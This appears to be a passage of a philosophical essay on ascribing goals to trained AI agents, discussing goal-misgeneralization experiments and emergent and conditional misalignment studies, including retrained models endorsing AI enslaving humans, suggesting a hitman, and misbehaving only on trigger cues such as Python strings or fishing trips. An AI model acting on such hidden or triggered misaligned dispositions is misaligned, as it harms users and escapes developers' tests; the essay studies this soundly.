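An interpretationist starts from a pattern already in the training record. Describing the agent's goal as "the red door, with 40 exceptions" shortens that record to less than a fifth of its length, and nothing the agent does next can change that. If this is all she means by the ascription, it implies nothing about the south side, and using it to predict is a bet that the pattern will continue. On the counterfactual reading, the ascription also covers what the agent would do in the new building, so a trip north counts against it. But she has seen only a small part of the data that this reading covers, and she is still betting on the rest.

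Such bets usually favour simple patterns. One way to make this exact is to give a pattern that takes L bits to state a starting probability proportional to 2^(−L). If patterns A and B fit the record equally well, then

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(L_B − L_A)

"It seeks the red door" and "it seeks the red door for 1,000 deliveries and the blue door after that" fit the training record equally well. If the extra clause takes 12 bits, the odds against the longer pattern are 4,096 to 1. Weighing patterns by length is a sensible way to dismiss many contrived candidates, but it doesn't help choose between red and north, whose descriptions are about equally long.

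The relevant measure of simplicity is how easily the network can learn a goal. Langosco and colleagues expect trained agents to pick up stand-ins for the intended goal that use features the network favours, or that bring success more often. In one test, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, leaving out runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. We could not have predicted this by counting bits in English, because "the yellow thing" is no shorter than "the line".

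### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play the video game CoinRun for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin.

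The agent still often got the coin, because the coin was often in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent's score is little evidence of even a moderately strong disposition to get coins. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment, making the coin invisible in some tests hardly changed the agent's score. In Langosco and colleagues' runs, however, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that completely ignored it would have, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

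Dispositionalists and interpretationists should both compare the coin with the most plausible rival goal. A dispositionalist who asks only whether the agent gets the coin in a suitable proportion of cases could mistake accidents for a disposition. An interpretationist who asks only whether "it wants the coin" predicts better than random guessing could make the same mistake, because an agent that runs to the right finds coins much more often than chance.

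The two accounts judge the failed prediction differently, at least at first. A dispositionalist will say that the agent never had the goal of getting the coin, only a disposition to run to the right, and that the training levels could not reveal the difference. An interpretationist can say that "it goes for the coin" was and still is a real pattern in those levels, but does not extend to the others. The dispositionalist's verdict is more useful to someone deciding whether to release the agent, and an interpretationist who considers possible as well as actual behaviour can agree with it.

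An interpretationist also has to decide whether the system has some other goal or none. Langosco and colleagues tested Orseau's method for telling agents from devices on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. In this method, an agent heads for some square, while a device follows fixed rules about what to do when facing a wall or an open square. When a path led reliably to where the goal square used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. In the first case the interpretationist should look for another goal, and in the second she should stop using the intentional stance.

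The agent might have been seeking the end wall, where the coin had always been, rather than simply running to the right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the system's *critic*, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

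### A few coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of them made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and raising the percentage increased this further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere.

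An interpretationist's explanation is that a small amount of variety makes the intended goal by far the shorter description of what earned reward. If the reward is somewhere other than the right-hand end in 2,000 of 100,000 levels, describing it as "at the right-hand end" requires about 14,000 bits to list which levels are exceptions, while "at the coin" has no exceptions.

This explanation does not work everywhere. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then retrained it with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though "go to the cheese" would have described the rewards perfectly. Networks evidently do not simply learn the shortest accurate description of their training.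 An observer who predicts that a network will follow a simple pattern is assuming something about how that kind of network learns, and needs evidence for the assumption.

A dispositionalist would add that training on the unusual levels changed the agent's weights, and so may have changed its dispositions. Testing the original agent on those levels without training it on them would have left it unchanged and shown that it ignored the coin.

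In these experiments, when the coin was always at the right-hand end and the cheese was always in one corner, the agents learned the place rather than the object. The red door was always on the north side, so an observer who knew nothing else should expect the parcel agent to go north. She should not be very confident, because the parcel agent may differ from those agents in what it can see and how its network is built.

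### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

In CoinRun the experimenters moved the coin, but an agent can also change its own conditions. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, and on apples once they are gone.

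One group of agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which some monsters were nearly always left. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, so they gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

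Unlike the parcel agent's training, the short episodes contained evidence that could separate the two goals, because the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. But always preferring shields worked well enough over 25 steps that training didn't eliminate the preference.

The agents did not always prefer shields either. With the monsters gone, they collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would, though fewer than the agents trained for longer. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the extreme wrong one. A dispositionalist can describe how strongly the agents prefer shields with and without monsters. An interpretationist can use the same description, or call it "shields before apples" and tolerate more noise, so their verdicts hardly differ here. Both would also learn to ask what an agent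 will do in the conditions its own success creates, which a test of 25 steps would miss.

Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, and conclude that behaviour does not reveal a unique goal independent of the environment. Both accounts can use this idea without accepting that an agent's goal changes whenever its surroundings do, by stating the range of conditions that an ascription covers. For example, "it collects shields when monsters are present" is true of these agents, but adding "only" before "when" would make it false. If an ascription states no range, it is unclear whether behaviour after conditions change refutes it.

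### Whether the forecasts ever differ

The accounts seem to lead to different verdicts and different experiments, but it is less clear that they predict different behaviour. To test this, give a dispositionalist and an interpretationist the same information about the parcel agent. Suppose they both conclude from experiments like CoinRun that it is 70 percent likely to steer by compass and 30 percent likely to steer by colour. Suppose also that it misses the door it steers for 4 percent of the time, with the misses spread evenly over the other three doors. Then the probability that it goes to the red door on the south side is

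(0.30 × 96%) + (0.70 × 1.33%) ≈ 30%

Both accounts give the same answer because the 70 percent comes from a separate assumption about how networks learn. A proponent of either account could accept or reject that assumption.

If the agent does go south, they will also revise their opinions by the same amount. An agent that steers by colour is 72 times as likely to go south as one that steers by compass (96 divided by 1.33), so a single delivery there raises the probability that the agent steers by colour from 30 percent to about 97 percent.

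Dennett's test for a real pattern does not guarantee that a short description of one set of data will fit data outside it. This counts against the objection that interpretationism, by tying goals to short descriptions, predicts that those descriptions will continue to fit. A dispositionalist who thinks that training favours simple mechanisms can make the same prediction.

A better objection appeals to rationality. Suppose all the corridors are closed and the only way to the red door is a lift the agent has never used. Somebody who treats the agent as rational, with a desire to reach the red door and a belief that the lift goes there, will predict that it takes the lift. Somebody with only a list of its past responses has no reason to predict this. But the dispositions that make up the goal include finding other routes, so a dispositionalist who ascribes the goal makes the same prediction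 as the person who treats the agent as rational. Both assume that an agent that reaches the door by familiar means will also find unfamiliar ones, which may not be true of an agent trained only in corridors.

So the accounts by themselves do not predict different behaviour, but they may encourage different habits of testing. A dispositionalist will want to test many kinds of conditions, including rare ones, and to check that the causal base has not changed. An interpretationist will look for the conditions in which predictions from the best competing patterns differ most. Both habits lead to the same experiment for the two doors, which is to repaint the building, but they may lead to different experiments for a language model that people can ask anything.

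### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Language models have given both habits a hard test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe what happened when they gave the model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks, as one would expect. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested to a user who was fed up with her husband that she hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none before the extra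 training. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the proportion was about 50 percent. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

This effect is called emergent misalignment. In CoinRun the agent's surroundings changed while its weights stayed the same, but here the researchers changed the weights and then asked ordinary questions. A dispositionalist need not conclude that the original model was secretly malicious, because retraining changed its causal base and gave it new dispositions. But she had no way to predict those dispositions from the training examples. A list of the trained behaviour would have led her to expect only insecure code.

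An interpretationist might have done better by asking what sort of assistant would hand over flawed code without a warning. One answer is a malicious assistant, which would also give bad advice about husbands. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this idea. When they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. They suggest that the assistant's perceived intent during training matters, as well as what it writes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. An interpretationist could say that subtle errors look more like deceit, but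 it is easy to find such an explanation once the result is known.

"It wants to harm people" is a poor goal ascription for the retrained GPT-4o. Only one in five of its answers to the selected questions was misaligned, and Betley and colleagues call the misconduct diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A dispositionalist can describe a weak tendency to give harmful answers without deciding what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve. An interpretationist can say that the answers contain a real pattern, perhaps something like a bad character, but that not every pattern of misconduct is the pursuit of a goal.

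### Fishing trips and Python strings

Betley and colleagues noticed that the retrained models misbehaved more when a question resembled the training data in format, for instance when it asked for the answer as code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied what this means for attempts to cure the problem. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. When the code made up 20 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told the same model to put its answers in a template as a Python string, 22.3 percent of its answers to those questions were misaligned.

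In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes. The 20 percent that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip.

Somebody who tested these models only with standard questions would have had excellent evidence about standard questions and poor evidence about anything else. Suppose that 1 percent of users' requests ask for a Python string, and that the two rates for the mixed-code model apply to all requests. The overall rate of misaligned answers is then at most

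(0.01 × 22.3%) + (0.99 × 0.4%) ≈ 0.6%

A dispositionalist who samples requests as they come in will find that the model almost always behaves well, but a programmer who always asks for Python strings will see it misbehave more than a fifth of the time. Real rates would probably be lower, because the researchers chose questions that tend to bring out misalignment. The interpretationist has the same difficulty, since "it is a helpful assistant" is an excellent short description of the first set of answers but a much worse one of the second. Both need to say which requests their ascriptions cover, because a single average rate would mislead the programmer.

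A dispositionalist can't easily know in advance which stimulus conditions to list. Dubiński and colleagues also tested "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but later instructions of a similar form could trigger it, even when they had the opposite meaning. This is a problem for anyone using the intentional stance, because a rational agent that understood the instruction would behave better when told to do the opposite. An interpretationist does best here to switch to the design stance and treat the instruction as a trigger. A dispositionalist can add the instruction to her list of stimulus conditions, but she had no more reason than the interpretationist to expect its effect.

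The follow-up also weakens one of the earlier controls, in which users asked for insecure code in order to learn. GPT-4.1 trained on this data became significantly misaligned when the test questions included cues from the training. The innocent reason for the code had reduced misconduct on ordinary questions but did not eliminate it.

Fixes applied after the bad training did not fully work either. Some models remained misaligned on prompts with coding cues even after 10,000 examples of good behavior. The developer of such a model might easily conclude from the standard tests that it was fixed.

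### What a look inside adds to a forecast

If testing can miss the conditions that matter, an engineer may hope to find them by examining the agent's network. On a dispositional account, this gives her evidence about the disposition's causal base. If the same parts of the network make the agent turn towards the red door in two buildings, she has a reason to expect the same behaviour in a third. For an interpretationist, the internal evidence helps her decide which of several equally good patterns in the agent's behaviour is likely to continue.

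The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues is useful because it combined both kinds of evidence about one language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. For each combination of size and density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, which should not matter to a system whose goal was the marked square. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is good evidence against rival explanations, such as that the model heads for the top right corner. The same kind of test would have shown that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin. The model performed worse on harder grids. The proportion of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 percent on the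 smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest.

Under other changes, the model was drawn to objects that looked important. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" would not have predicted that preference.

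Predicting the model's moves from its internal activity had mixed success. A probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model had reasoned in writing and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves exactly right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the network does contain information about what the model will do. But the simple behavioural forecast that the model will take a shortest path was right for about 87 percent of moves, averaged over the five grid sizes. The comparison is not quite fair, because there are often two equally short paths and the probe had to predict the move the model actually made. Still, anyone predicting the next move would do well to start with the goal and use the probe as a supplement.

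Probes are more promising for predicting mistakes, since the map decoded from the model accounted for more than half of its wrong moves. But Arghal and colleagues could change the moves only by intervening in all the network's layers at once, and only at certain points in the text, such as the grid. As with the CoinRun critic, information readable from part of the system need not be what controls its behavior.

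There is some evidence that internal measurements can predict conduct after further training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity that test questions produced in models before any narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that the narrow training shifted the models' activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. These findings might help an engineer choose which untested questions to try first, which would be useful under either account because nobody can try every question.

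### Testing more widely or looking deeper

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should put behaviour first. They criticise the method of finding an internal state and then checking whether it has the standard features of a belief, desire or intention, mainly because probes are too coarse to rule out other explanations.

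Their clearest example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A probe that has learned to separate true sentences from false ones may pick up either. To find out which, one has to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does.

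Although they don't say so, the same worry applies to goals. A probe that finds "red door" in the parcel agent's network may have found the agent's goal, or only an instruction it is following today.

Friedman and Duede borrow a lesson from neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. By applying such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would have missed if they hadn't known from the fish's behaviour what to look for inside.

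For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and what is already in the conversation. They describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues varied the conversation content. The models stated an opinion, for example on banning single-use plastics, and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their opinions and their choices shifted. One can learn about these shifts and take account of them without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

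The tests should also be *severe*, meaning that the system would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. A single delivery in the repainted building would be a severe test of "it seeks the red door", because an agent that steers by compass would almost certainly go elsewhere. That agent would have done just as well in the training deliveries, so they were not a severe test.

Friedman and Duede admit that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and they consider slow, step-by-step progress a virtue of their approach. This is reasonable advice about when to trust a system, but it gives an engineer no prediction of how the system will behave in contexts she has not yet examined.

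Defenders of internal methods can use this point. Goldstein and Levinstein, quoted by Friedman and Duede, say that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to them. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure of goals is behavioural, concede that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if an early choice takes them into different surroundings. They think that working out the algorithm a network has learned might reveal its goal in a way that survives a distribution shift, though they said in 2024 that this kind of research was still at a very early stage. The audits for hidden objectives also showed that good behaviour in tests can hide a bad goal.

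Someone with access to every weight can still misunderstand a model, and the CoinRun critic shows how easy it is to look at the wrong part. But the fishing-trip result is at least as serious a problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone, because a tester who did not know about the poisoned fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

A dispositionalist and an interpretationist should both agree with Friedman and Duede about what would confirm a forecast, since on both accounts a goal ascription has to fit what the system does. They can still use internal evidence to decide what to test. Suppose an engineer finds that altering the parcel agent's colour signals never changes which way it turns, while altering its compass reading always does. She can then predict, before anyone repaints anything, that the agent will go north, and check the prediction with one delivery.
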